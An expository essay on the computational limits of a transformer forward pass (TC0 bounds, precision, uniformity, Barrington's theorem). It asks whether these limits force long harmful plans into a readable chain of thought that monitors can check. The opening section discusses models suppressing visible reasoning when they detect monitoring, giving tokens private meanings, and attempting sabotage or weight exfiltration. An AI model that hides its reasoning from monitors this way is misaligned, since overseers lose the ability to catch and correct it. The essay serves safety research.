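# What a transformer can compute in one forward pass, and whether that limits hidden planning

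## The claim to be judged and the background it needs

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To choose each token, the network runs all the text so far through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is. A model that needs more steps than one pass allows can write down intermediate results and read them back before it answers. This intermediate text is called its chain of thought.

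Some AI safety researchers think that if long reasoning has to go through written text, a model cannot work out a long, harmful plan without leaving something for a monitor to catch. The current form of the claim comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by some forty researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They say that once a transformer's reasoning involves enough serial steps, each needing the result of the one before, part of it has to pass through the chain of thought. Once a task is hard enough, they write, a model "must use chain of thought as a form of working memory."

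They distinguish this necessity from a weaker observation, that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. That tendency can fade with further training, and a model that detects monitoring might suppress it. The necessity, if it is real, is more valuable because it would hold whatever the model's aims were.

People have begun to build on this argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for evaluations to establish that models cannot cause catastrophes in a single forward pass. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, refers readers to the diagram Korbak and colleagues use to explain the argument in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

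### Four premises

The inference from "few layers" to "no hidden planning" (working out a course of several dependent steps without a readable trace) needs four things to be true:

1. One forward pass can carry out only a small number of steps that depend on one another.
2. The plans that people worry about need more dependent steps than that.
3. A model can get more dependent steps only by emitting tokens and taking them back in.
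4. People, or the automated monitors they build, can understand those tokens.

These statements call for different kinds of evidence. The limit on a single pass is a matter of mathematics, but the claim depends heavily on what "small" means, and a theorem about growth rates does not give a number for it.

Whether dangerous plans exceed the limit is partly an empirical question, and it is easy to assume the answer by accident. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about the paper, Korbak defines a sufficiently difficult task as one that an agent cannot complete without chain of thought. Difficult tasks then need chain of thought by definition, and the remaining question is whether dangerous actions, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to an outside server, are difficult in that sense. The paper calls this likely for many of the most severe risks but leaves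 the general question open, since some dangerous actions may take hardly any reasoning.

A standard transformer can add depth to its computation only by generating more tokens, but engineers can build architectures that don't have this limit.

Korbak and colleagues attribute readability not to depth but to training on human text, which leaves models with a habit of using words roughly as people do. They accept that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. They also accept that, even when the text is perfectly legible, the depth argument implies only that some of the reasoning appears in it, and the incriminating part could be elsewhere.

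### How information moves through the layers

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) are surveys that give the standard formal description of the architecture. If the text so far has n tokens, the network turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. This gives a row of n vectors, which each layer in turn replaces with a new row of n vectors.

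Inside a layer two things happen. The attention step moves information between positions. For each position i the layer computes a query vector q(i), a key vector k(i) and a value vector v(i), all by multiplying the incoming vector with matrices that training has fixed. It then scores every pair of positions,

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d_key,

where d_key is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1:

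α(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, m), summed over all positions m.

At position i, attention multiplies each value vector v(j) by its weight α(i, j), sums the results, and multiplies the sum by one more fixed matrix. A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, moving no information between positions. The layer adds the output of each step to the vector already at that position.

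Language models that generate text also use future masking. The network sets s(i, j) to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so later positions get a weight of zero and information never travels from right to left.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the next forward pass runs on n + 1 tokens.

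The consequences are easiest to see in a toy model with three layers that reads a prompt of three tokens and emits a fourth. Each cell in the grid below represents one vector, and the value in it is the number of layers on the longest chain of dependent steps leading to that vector.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 (emitted token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
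| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the first three columns, no chain is longer than three steps. A path can cross from the first token to the third, but attention moves information between tokens only from a layer's input to that same layer's output. Every move to the right is therefore also a move up, and the model has only three layers. A longer prompt adds columns but no rows. With a thousand-token prompt, the toy model does far more work in parallel, but it still does only three layers of work in sequence.

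No vector passes from a higher layer to a lower one. The vector at the top of the third column, for example, cannot enter layer 1 of the fourth, because layer 1 takes in only the row beneath it. Only the emitted token gets from the top of the stack to the bottom. Its choice depended on all three layers, so the chain of layers is 3 long at the start of the fourth column and 6 long at its end. If the model feeds back ten tokens in turn, the longest chain grows to 33 layers.

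In this picture, later positions receive a great deal from earlier ones besides text. Layer 3 in the fourth column draws on the vectors that layer 2 produced in all the earlier columns, and none of those vectors is readable. A model can therefore silently prepare material at one position and use it at a later one, but it cannot use that channel to build a chain of steps longer than the number of layers. A standard transformer can do a lot of hidden work in parallel, and the safety argument depends entirely on the limit to how much it can do in sequence.

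The downward route is also narrow. An internal vector can hold thousands of numbers, while a token is a single choice from a vocabulary and carries fewer than 17 bits if that vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call such points interpretable bottlenecks. In their description, unreadable paths go up or right, and can also go down only if the chain of thought stops being interpretable. They use this to define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between two points that people can read.

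### Circuits, size and depth

Layers are a poor unit for measuring a transformer's computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalization step should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer should count the same as a single matrix multiplication when it does much more. Complexity theory offers a unit that does not depend on how an engineer divides the model into layers.

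A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never form a loop. The circuit receives input values, each gate computes its result once all its inputs have arrived, and an output gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

Suppose we add the eight numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 using gates that each add two numbers. Adding them one at a time takes seven gates in a chain, where each gate after the first needs the previous gate's output, so the size and depth are both 7. If we arrange the gates in a tree instead, four gates add neighbouring pairs in the first round to give 4, 5, 14 and 8, two gates add those results in the second to give 9 and 22, and one gate adds those in the third to give 31. The size is still 7, but the depth is now 3. Adding n numbers this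 way takes log₂ n rounds (rounded up), so a million numbers take 20 rounds.

With one processor for every gate, a circuit's depth is the time the computation takes. Depth therefore measures serial work, the steps that must happen one after another however many processors are available. A task's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that can do it, which may take fewer steps than the most obvious method. For example, adding a column of eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps in sequence, but the task needs only three if pairs are added in parallel.

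The definition must also limit size. Otherwise, a circuit could answer any yes-or-no question about n bits by encoding a table of all 2ⁿ answers, which takes very little depth if gates can take any number of inputs. For 100 bits, the table would have more than 10³⁰ entries. Theorists rule out such circuits by requiring polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

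A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so handling texts of any length requires a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length n. Theorists study how the size and depth of these circuits grow with n. A transformer resembles a circuit family of constant depth, in which the number of levels does not grow with n.

### The classes from AC0 to P

A complexity class is the set of all problems that can be solved with given resources. The table lists the six classes that matter here, and each contains the one above it.

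| Class | Resources | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size, gates for AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs to AND and OR | Adding two whole numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two whole numbers; sorting; parity (is the number of 1s odd?) |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, polynomial size, gates with at most two inputs | Evaluating a formula made of AND, OR and NOT |
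| L | An ordinary sequential computer whose working memory grows only as log n | Deciding whether a path links two points in an undirected graph |
| NC | Depth up to some fixed power of log n, polynomial size, gates with at most two inputs | Computing the determinant of a matrix |
| P | An ordinary sequential computer that runs for polynomial time | Working out the output of a given circuit |

TC0 is the important class here because *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the number of bits in each number inside the network is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The theorem covers a single pass, not chain of thought, because a model that conditions on its own earlier output falls outside the paper's formal setup. Majority gates are needed because attention averages over all positions at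 once, and a constant number of levels of AND and OR gates cannot do that kind of counting.

These inclusions hold because each class can be simulated within the next. Two-input gates can count a majority gate's inputs in logarithmic depth, and a constant number of such levels still has logarithmic depth, so TC0 lies inside NC1. A machine in L has enough memory for a few counters or pointers into the input, so it can evaluate an NC1 circuit branch by branch while tracking only the current path. This puts NC1 inside L. Such a machine has only polynomially many possible states, and parallel processors can trace how those states lead to one another in few rounds by finding all jumps of one step, then two, then four, and so on. L therefore lies inside NC. One processor can do the work of polynomially many by taking their jobs in turn, so NC lies inside P.

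Whether the classes really differ is a much harder question. Theorists have proved that no AC0 family computes majority or parity, so TC0 is larger than AC0. From TC0 upward, nobody has proved that any two neighbouring rows of the table differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is open even whether TC0 equals P, which would mean that constant-depth circuits could do everything an ordinary computer does in polynomial time. Hardly anyone expects this. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and that NC is smaller than P. If NC is smaller than P, some feasible problems are inherently sequential, and adding processors cannot speed them up dramatically.

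Cryptography partly explains the lack of proofs. Cryptographers have good reason to think that TC0 circuits can generate numbers that no efficient test can tell apart from random ones. If so, the usual style of argument against small circuits cannot work against TC0. For the safety claim, this means that saying "one forward pass cannot do this" about a task that an ordinary computer does quickly will normally rely on a conjecture. These conjectures are widely believed, though, and some of the four premises are easier for a sceptic to challenge.

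### Uniformity, reductions and completeness

A circuit family has one circuit for each input length, and the definition doesn't require those circuits to be related. As a result, a family can solve problems that no computer can. Suppose no algorithm can decide which whole numbers belong to some set, and the problem is to tell whether the length of a string of 1s is in that set. For each length the answer is a fixed yes or no, so a trivial circuit can have it wired in. Uniformity excludes such families by requiring that one simple program, given n, can print the circuit for length n. Merrill and Sabharwal allow that program working memory proportional to log n. Their theorem is about uniform TC0, which is a suitable class for transformers because a trained transformer applies the same weights to inputs of every length.

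Uniformity also makes it possible to prove outright that some problems lie outside TC0. Strobl and colleagues list one example, computing the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside TC0, for a stricter notion of uniformity than the one in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem. Theorists believe the permanent is far harder than anything in P, so the result does little to settle whether everyday tasks are in TC0.

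Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an easily computed translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so anyone who can solve B can also solve A. The translation must be easy to compute because otherwise it could do the hard part of solving A itself. In this area, "easy to compute" usually means that the translation runs in logarithmic memory or in constant depth.

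A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, so complete problems are the hardest in the class. The last entry in the table, computing the output of a given circuit, is complete for P under reductions that use logarithmic memory. If a uniform TC0 family could solve it, a machine with logarithmic memory could too, because uniform TC0 lies inside L. That machine could then solve any problem in P by translating it into a circuit question, so L and P would be equal, which almost nobody believes.

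Merrill and Sabharwal use this method to argue that a log-precision transformer cannot perfectly solve certain formal planning problems in one pass. Their conclusion depends on the larger class being truly larger than TC0, and it applies only once the input is long enough. On short inputs, a transformer may still get every instance right.

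## Choosing a formal model and proving the bound

Theorems about transformers are theorems about simplified mathematical models of them, and the results depend heavily on the simplifications. A transformer can run any computer program in one model but cannot tell whether most of its input tokens are the letter a in another. Most of the difference comes from how many bits the network's numbers have, how attention distributes its weight, and whether the transformer may write tokens before it answers. What we can conclude from a theorem also depends on how similar the circuits for different input lengths must be.

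### Numerical precision

Constant precision matches how computers work, since they store each number in a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32 in a language model. It causes trouble in the theory, which covers inputs of every length. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n. If n is large enough, a fixed number of bits cannot represent a value that small, and the weight rounds to zero.

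Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that with p bits of precision, at most 2^(2^p) attention weights can be above zero. The bfloat16 format allows attention to be spread evenly over 2¹³⁴ tokens, far more than any prompt contains, and float16 allows about 67 million. An 8-bit format allows only 2,048 tokens, fewer than many prompts contain.

Rounding also keeps a constant-precision model from counting. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tiny number format that has no 9 and rounds it to 8. In this format, (1 + 4) + 5 is 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8. In any fixed format, if the software adds numbers in increasing order, then past some limit, further copies of the same number leave the sum unchanged.

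With constant precision, a forward pass can solve only problems in AC0, the class without majority gates. This limit seems too pessimistic. For example, theorists have proved that a constant-precision model cannot recognize strings of a's followed by equally many b's, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that trained transformers learn a harder version of this task, even at long lengths. These findings are compatible because the proof applies only to strings longer than 2^(2^p), where p is the number of bits of precision, and real models never reach that length.

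Logarithmic precision avoids the problem by letting the number of bits grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the prompt. Identifying one position among 2,048 takes 11 bits, and identifying one among a million takes 20. With this precision, a model can average over its whole input and point to a few positions, but it can't fit the whole input into one vector. Merrill and Sabharwal consider this realistic, since 16 or 32 bits is small compared with the length of a typical context. The resulting complexity class is TC0.

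Some theorists allow even more precision, either a number of bits that grows as a power of n or no limit at all. Nobody could build such a model, but it helps to know whether the bound depends on rounding, because if it does, better arithmetic might remove it.

### Why the early proofs of Turing completeness don't apply

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited time and memory can. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing complete, which seems to contradict the earlier claims about shallow circuits.

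Their model differs from a real forward pass in two ways. It uses fractions of arbitrary precision, so a single number can store an unlimited amount of information. Strobl and colleagues note that the same assumption had earlier made recurrent networks look more powerful in theory than they were in practice. The model also feeds its output back in as input and can run for any number of steps before it answers.

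Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how such proofs generally work. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. For each step of the machine, the transformer emits a token that records what the head wrote and how it moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's position, finds the last step when the head was there, and looks up what it wrote. The simulation takes a long series of forward passes.

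The extra tokens matter more than the precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax transformers are Turing complete with only logarithmic precision if their chain of thought has no length limit. Conversely, Chiang (2024) shows in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that a transformer with averaging attention stays in TC0 even with exact arithmetic, as long as it answers in one pass. The early proofs are correct but do not cover what a model can compute in a single pass.

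### Kinds of attention

The attention described earlier uses softmax, which gives every position some weight. Theorists often replace it with something easier to analyse. Suppose that a head gives four positions the scores 2, 5, 5 and 1:

- Unique hard attention puts all the weight on one top-scoring position, say the leftmost, so the second position gets everything.
- Averaging attention, also called average-hard or saturated attention, divides the weight equally among the top-scoring positions, so the second and third get one half each.
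- Softmax gives the second and third about 48% each, the first about 2% and the fourth about 1%.

The early limits were for hard attention. Michael Hahn in 2020, and Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank in 2022, showed that hard-attention transformers can solve only problems in non-uniform AC0. Unique hard attention selects one vector and does no adding, so AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to simulate it. These results apply only weakly to real models, because their attention adds vectors together.

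William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith extended the method to saturated attention in 2022. Saturated attention can average over many positions, which requires counting, so they needed threshold gates, which test whether the number of 1s among their inputs reaches some fixed value. (Majority gates are one kind of threshold gate, and circuits built with either give the same class.) They proved a bound of non-uniform TC0. Saturated attention is a reasonable stand-in for softmax, because multiplying all the scores by a large enough number brings softmax close to it, and Strobl and colleagues report an argument that trained transformers behave roughly this way. It is still an idealization, and Merrill and Sabharwal dropped it in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, where they proved their main result, a bound for uniform circuits.

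### How the choices combine

The last choice is which uniformity condition to use. The condition described earlier, which limits the program's memory to about log n, is called log-space uniformity. In the stricter log-time version, a program must answer questions about individual gates, such as whether gate 17 feeds gate 40, in time proportional to log n, which is about as long as it takes to read the gates' numbers.

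The table shows what each choice implies for a single forward pass. Each row assumes softmax attention and logarithmic precision unless it lists a different choice.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Constant precision | Matches the hardware | AC0 |
| Logarithmic precision | Lets a head average over the whole input | TC0 |
| Polynomial precision | Shows whether better arithmetic would help | TC0 |
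| Unlimited precision | Matches the definition of a transformer on paper | TC0 with averaging attention; TC0 with softmax if the output is never extremely close to the borderline between yes and no |
| Unique hard attention | Easy to analyse | AC0, even with arbitrary fractions |
| Averaging attention | Resembles trained models and is simpler than softmax | TC0 |
| Softmax attention | Used in practice | TC0 |
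| Non-uniform circuits | Simplest proof | Non-uniform TC0, which contains problems no computer can solve |
| Log-space uniform circuits | Allows comparison with L and P | A subset of L |
| Log-time uniform circuits | Gives the tightest of these bounds | A class for which some impossibility results need no conjecture |

No choice in the table is known to take a single pass beyond TC0, and constant precision and unique hard attention make the class smaller. The only case the proof does not cover is softmax with unlimited precision when a model's decisions depend on extremely small differences.

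### The proof of the TC0 bound

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the bound by building a threshold circuit that computes the same function as a given transformer. The transformer has d layers and takes n input tokens. Each vector inside it has c log n bits in total, where c is a constant.

The first step handles every operation that involves only a few vectors at a time, including scoring a pair of positions, multiplying a vector by its attention weight, and applying the feed-forward network. Each operation's input is a constant multiple of log n bits long, and a circuit can compute any function of so few bits from a lookup table.

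The table takes three rows of gates. The first row negates the input bits. The second has one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only for that input. The third has one OR gate for each output bit, connected to the AND gates of the inputs for which that bit should be 1. If the function reads c log n bits and produces m bits, there are 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, and the circuit needs at most n^c + c log n + m gates. For n = 1,000 tokens and c = 2, this is about a million gates.

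A lookup table for the entire prompt would need exponentially many gates, but a table for a single vector needs only polynomially many because the vector is so short. The construction works for any function, and changing the feed-forward network changes only the table's entries, so the bound holds whatever weights training produces.

The second step handles the sums in attention, where the circuit must add n numbers, one from each position. Together these numbers have too many bits for a lookup table, but earlier work had shown that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can add n whole numbers of n bits each.

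A transformer's numbers are floating-point numbers of the form m · 2^e, with mantissa m and exponent e. To add them, the circuit first multiplies them all by the same power of two to make them whole numbers. It then adds these exactly and keeps only the leading bits of the result. With logarithmic precision, an exponent has about log n bits, so its size is at most some power of n. The whole numbers therefore have only polynomially many bits, and the circuit stays within its size limit.

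The third step puts the pieces together. One layer requires the following stages, each of which runs in parallel for all positions and all heads:

1. Compute the scores from a lookup table, at depth 3.
2. Add the scores to get the total that normalizes the weights, at depth d⊕.
3. Multiply each vector by its normalized weight from a lookup table, at depth 3.
4. Add the weighted vectors, at depth d⊕.
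5. Combine the heads and apply the feed-forward network from a lookup table, at depth 3.

The symbol d⊕ stands for the depth of the circuit that adds n floating-point numbers. One layer then has depth 9 + 2d⊕. Turning the tokens and their positions into the first row of vectors takes one more lookup table, so the depth of the whole transformer is

3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d.

For a toy model with three layers, the formula gives a depth of 3 + 3(9 + 2d⊕) = 30 + 6d⊕. Merrill and Sabharwal don't give a value for d⊕, but if it were 10, the depth would be 90. The formula doesn't include the length of the prompt, so a longer prompt doesn't make the circuit deeper, though it does require more gates.

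The formula proves that depth stays constant as n grows, which is all the theorem needs. But 90 is not the number of serial steps in a real three-layer model. The count relies on lookup tables that fit any calculation on a few vectors into three rows, and for vectors of realistic width those tables would be far too large to build.

The formal model also lets every position attend to every other, while language models mask later positions. In their paper on logic, Merrill and Sabharwal note that masking would not change the result, and neither would having the model choose a next token instead of answering yes or no.

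### What the uniform version adds

So far the proof shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each input length n. For the uniform version, Merrill and Sabharwal must also show that a program with memory proportional to log n can print these circuits.

To print a lookup table, the program runs through all n^c possible inputs with a counter, which takes c log n bits of memory. For each input, it calculates the function's output and connects the gates accordingly. This calculation must also fit in the small memory, so the function can no longer be arbitrary. Feed-forward networks that do ordinary arithmetic on short numbers meet this condition. The program also pads the copies of each building block to the same size, so that it can work out any gate's number by simple arithmetic without storing what it has already printed.

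The circuit and its depth formula stay the same, but the conclusion is much more useful because the earlier argument, that a transformer cannot solve P-complete problems in one pass unless L = P, works only for uniform TC0.

### An equivalent logic

Merrill and Sabharwal later tightened the bound to log-time uniform TC0. This class is equivalent to first-order logic with majority, or FO(M), which makes it easier to understand what a forward pass can do.

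A sentence in FO(M) makes a statement about positions in the input. It can say which token is at a position, compare positions, read individual bits of a position's number, and combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". As in ordinary logic, it can say that a statement holds for some position (∃) or for all positions (∀). It can also say that a statement holds for at least half of all positions, written M. The following sentence describes strings of a's followed by equally many b's:

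M i. a(i) ∧ M j. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k, ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

At least half of the tokens must be a, at least half must be b, and no b may come before an a. The string aaaabbbb satisfies all three conditions. The string aaabbbbb has too few a's, and baaaabbb has a b before the a's.

Every log-precision transformer that gives a yes-or-no answer has a fixed FO(M) sentence that gives the same answer on inputs of every length. The sentence may be enormous, but like the depth of the circuit, it doesn't grow with the prompt. The translation only goes from transformers to sentences, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences have no matching transformer.

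Allender's theorem about the permanent uses this stricter uniformity condition, so we know, without relying on any conjecture, that no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent in a single pass for every input length. Integer division is among the hardest problems in the class, so a forward pass is, in a formal sense, never harder than one long division. For any input, simple logical formulas define two whole numbers, possibly very long, such that a particular bit of their quotient is the transformer's answer.

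### Does more precision help?

The proof above breaks down if precision grows faster than log n. With polynomially many bits in the exponent, the whole numbers in the attention sum could become exponentially long, and no polynomial-size circuit could hold them. Chiang avoids this problem by sorting the numbers into blocks of similar magnitude and adding each block exactly. The blocks differ so much in magnitude that the largest block sum determines the result, except that the sign of the second largest may decide which way to round. Softmax transformers with polynomially many bits of precision therefore remain in log-time uniform TC0.

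Averaging attention needs no rounding if the weights are fractions and the model has no layer normalization (a rescaling step), because every value in the network is then a fraction that the circuit can store as a pair of whole numbers. Each layer multiplies the required number of bits by at most a constant times n. With three layers, the numbers may therefore need on the order of n³ bits, which is large but still polynomial.

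Exact softmax is harder because the exponential function produces irrational numbers. Chiang shows that a TC0 circuit can approximate the output to within 2^(−q), where q may be any fixed power of n. If the transformer's output is always more than 2^(−q) from the threshold between yes and no, the circuit gives the same answer.

He accepts that nobody could compute with this much precision. But the result closes one possible loophole in the safety argument, because it shows that an engineer cannot take the model beyond TC0 by giving it more precise numbers. The limit comes from the fixed number of layers.

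### How close transformers come to the bound

There is some evidence that TC0 is close enough to what transformers can compute for the upper bound to be informative. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt contains a description of the circuit and its input. Each pair of layers evaluates one level of gates. The first layer fetches the values that feed into each gate, and the second counts how many are 1 and compares the count with the gate's threshold.

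A transformer that gets no such description has to rely on its own weights, and its size then limits what it can compute. Attention compares pairs of positions, so a layer performs roughly n² comparisons, while TC0 allows circuits whose number of gates is any fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can reach all of TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow as a power of n, but real models have vectors of fixed length.

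*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives the best exact results so far. It studies transformers that receive polynomially many filler tokens, which provide extra room for parallel work. These models can solve exactly the problems in log-space uniform AC0 with constant precision, and exactly those in log-space uniform TC0 with logarithmic precision. Raising the precision further does not enlarge the class. Softmax and averaging attention give the same classes, and so do narrow and wide vectors, provided that each position has at least on the order of log n bits in total.

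In these results, a constant-precision model stays in AC0 even if its width grows polynomially, because it still cannot count without limit. Only the values the model computes as it runs need growing precision. The weights can stay at low precision, which matters because developers often compress them to save memory.

Svete and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer, without filler tokens, cannot solve every problem in AC0 or TC0. They have to assume that larger polynomial-size circuits can solve more problems than smaller ones, which nobody has proved for uniform AC0 or TC0. If they are right, a normal forward pass is somewhat weaker than the 2022 theorem suggests.

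Fixed-precision models without information about token positions are weaker still. Ahvonen and colleagues study the original encoder–decoder design, in which one stack of layers reads the input and a second produces the output. Even when such a model feeds its output tokens back in, it can only recognize properties that depend on how often each token occurs, counted up to some maximum. For example, it can check whether the input contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's. Most language models receive position information, so this result mainly shows how much a theorem can depend on seemingly minor details.

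### The parallelism tradeoff

Engineers designed the transformer to run on many processors at once, which made it practical to train very large models. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this parallelism also causes its limits. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved in constant time with enough processors, so it is unsurprising that a highly parallel architecture falls within it. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture a general tradeoff, in which any architecture as easy to parallelize as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this idea speculative, and mention that the restriction could even be helpful if it steers training towards solutions that are easier to learn, though they have no evidence for that.

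If the conjecture is right, the safety argument depends less on the details of today's models. Developers need parallel training to build large models, so their next architecture would also be shallow.

Recent work on recurrent neural networks complicates this. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and updates an internal state after each. In a nonlinear network, each update must be computed after the previous one. In a linear network, each update is essentially a matrix multiplication, so a computer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, as in the earlier example of adding numbers in a tree.

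Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take it as established in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that linear recurrent networks are about as easy to parallelize in practice as transformers. They prove that some of these networks can nevertheless solve NC1-complete problems, and that others can solve problems complete for a larger class, PNC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most researchers believe, these networks can do things in one pass that a transformer cannot. *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes a hybrid that adds similar recurrence to a transformer. The hybrid also stays within PNC1, and its parallel running time grows only logarithmically with input length.

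The strict version of the conjecture therefore looks false, because an architecture can be about as parallel as a transformer in practice without being confined to TC0. A looser version still seems plausible, because the gain is only from constant to logarithmic depth, which means a few dozen rounds per layer even for very long prompts. Nonlinear recurrent networks can do much more, solving problems complete for L, or for P if their precision is polynomial, but Merrill and colleagues argue that this power makes it impossible to parallelize them as efficiently as transformers. A developer who wanted a model to do long serial computations in its hidden state would probably have to accept slower training.

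## Deciding whether a task lies beyond the bound

To apply the TC0 bound to a task, theorists look for a complexity class for which the task is complete. They then ask whether that class is larger than TC0, and whether this is proven or only believed. Merrill and Sabharwal do this for several reasoning problems, including solving linear equations, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and planning. For every problem except planning, they name a conjecture on which the result depends.

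The method works only for families of questions whose inputs can grow without limit. A single chess position has no complexity class, because a circuit could have the answer built in. How the input describes the problem also matters. The difficulty of planning, for example, depends greatly on whether the planner gets a complete map or only the rules for moving around.

### Tracking five objects

Suppose five cups in a row hold balls A, B, C, D and E, and a text lists swaps. Starting from ABCDE, swapping cups 1 and 3 gives CBADE, swapping cups 3 and 5 gives CBEDA, and swapping cups 2 and 4 gives CDEBA. The task is to read a list of n swaps and work out where the balls end up.

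Mathematicians call this the word problem for S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In the general version, each item on the list can be any of the 120 rearrangements. Each rearrangement can be made with at most four swaps, so the problem is just as hard when the list contains only swaps.

The same structure appears in ordinary text. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the examples of a story in which people trade coins, a Python program that swaps items in a list, and a chess game recorded as the start and end square of each move. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses the task to study state tracking in general, because any other state-tracking task in the same family can be translated into it when there are five or more objects.

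The task is in NC1 because a circuit can combine the rearrangements in a tree, like the numbers in the earlier addition example, looking up each pair in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A list of 1,000 rearrangements takes 10 rounds. Proving that the task is complete for NC1 is harder, because it requires showing that every other problem in NC1 can be translated into moving five balls around. That seems implausible, since the cups hold so little information at any moment.

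### Barrington's theorem

A branching program reads one input bit at a time and changes state based on its value. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved that polynomial-size programs with only five states at each step can solve exactly the problems in NC1.

The proof turns a formula made of AND, OR and NOT into a list of instructions. Each instruction specifies one input bit and two rearrangements, one for when the bit is 1 and one for when it is 0. Carrying out the whole list should return every ball to its starting cup if the formula is false, and move the balls by a 5-cycle if the formula is true. A 5-cycle is a rearrangement that, if repeated, takes each ball through all five cups.

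The list grows with the formula:

1. For a single input bit, one instruction is enough. It performs a 5-cycle σ if the bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0.
2. For NOT, add an instruction that undoes σ. If the original formula was true, the balls now return to their places. If it was false, they move by σ in reverse, which is also a 5-cycle.
3. For AND, take a list for f that performs σ when f is true and a list for g that performs τ when g is true. Run the list for f, then the list for g, then a version of f's list that performs σ in reverse, then a version of g's list that performs τ in reverse.
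4. For OR, use the fact that "f or g" means the same as "not (not f and not g)".

The AND step is the main part of the construction. If f is false, both of its lists do nothing, and the two lists for g cancel. If g is false, the two lists for f cancel in the same way. If both are true, the balls undergo σ, then τ, then σ in reverse, then τ in reverse. These need not cancel, because the order of rearrangements matters.

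For example, let σ move balls from cup 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let τ move them from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Applying σ, τ, the inverse of σ and the inverse of τ, in that order, takes a ball in cup 1 to cup 2, back to 1, then to 5 and finally to 3. Together, the four moves take balls from 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is another 5-cycle, so the next gate can use it. If that gate needs a different 5-cycle, relabelling the cups provides it without adding instructions.

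Each AND or OR makes the instruction list at most four times as long, so a formula of depth d needs at most 4^d instructions. A formula of depth 10 therefore needs at most about a million. In NC1, d is at most c log₂ n for some constant c, so the bound is 4^(c log₂ n) = n^(2c), which is polynomial in n. Cai and Lipton (*Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, 1994) reduced the length for a balanced formula of size s from about s² to about s^1.81. For a balanced formula of depth 10, which has size 1,024, that is roughly 280,000 instructions.

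Once the input is known, each instruction becomes one fixed rearrangement, and the list becomes an instance of the ball-tracking task. A 5-cycle moves every ball, so following a single ball tells us whether the formula is true. Finding where ball 5 ends up is therefore as hard as finding where all five balls end up.

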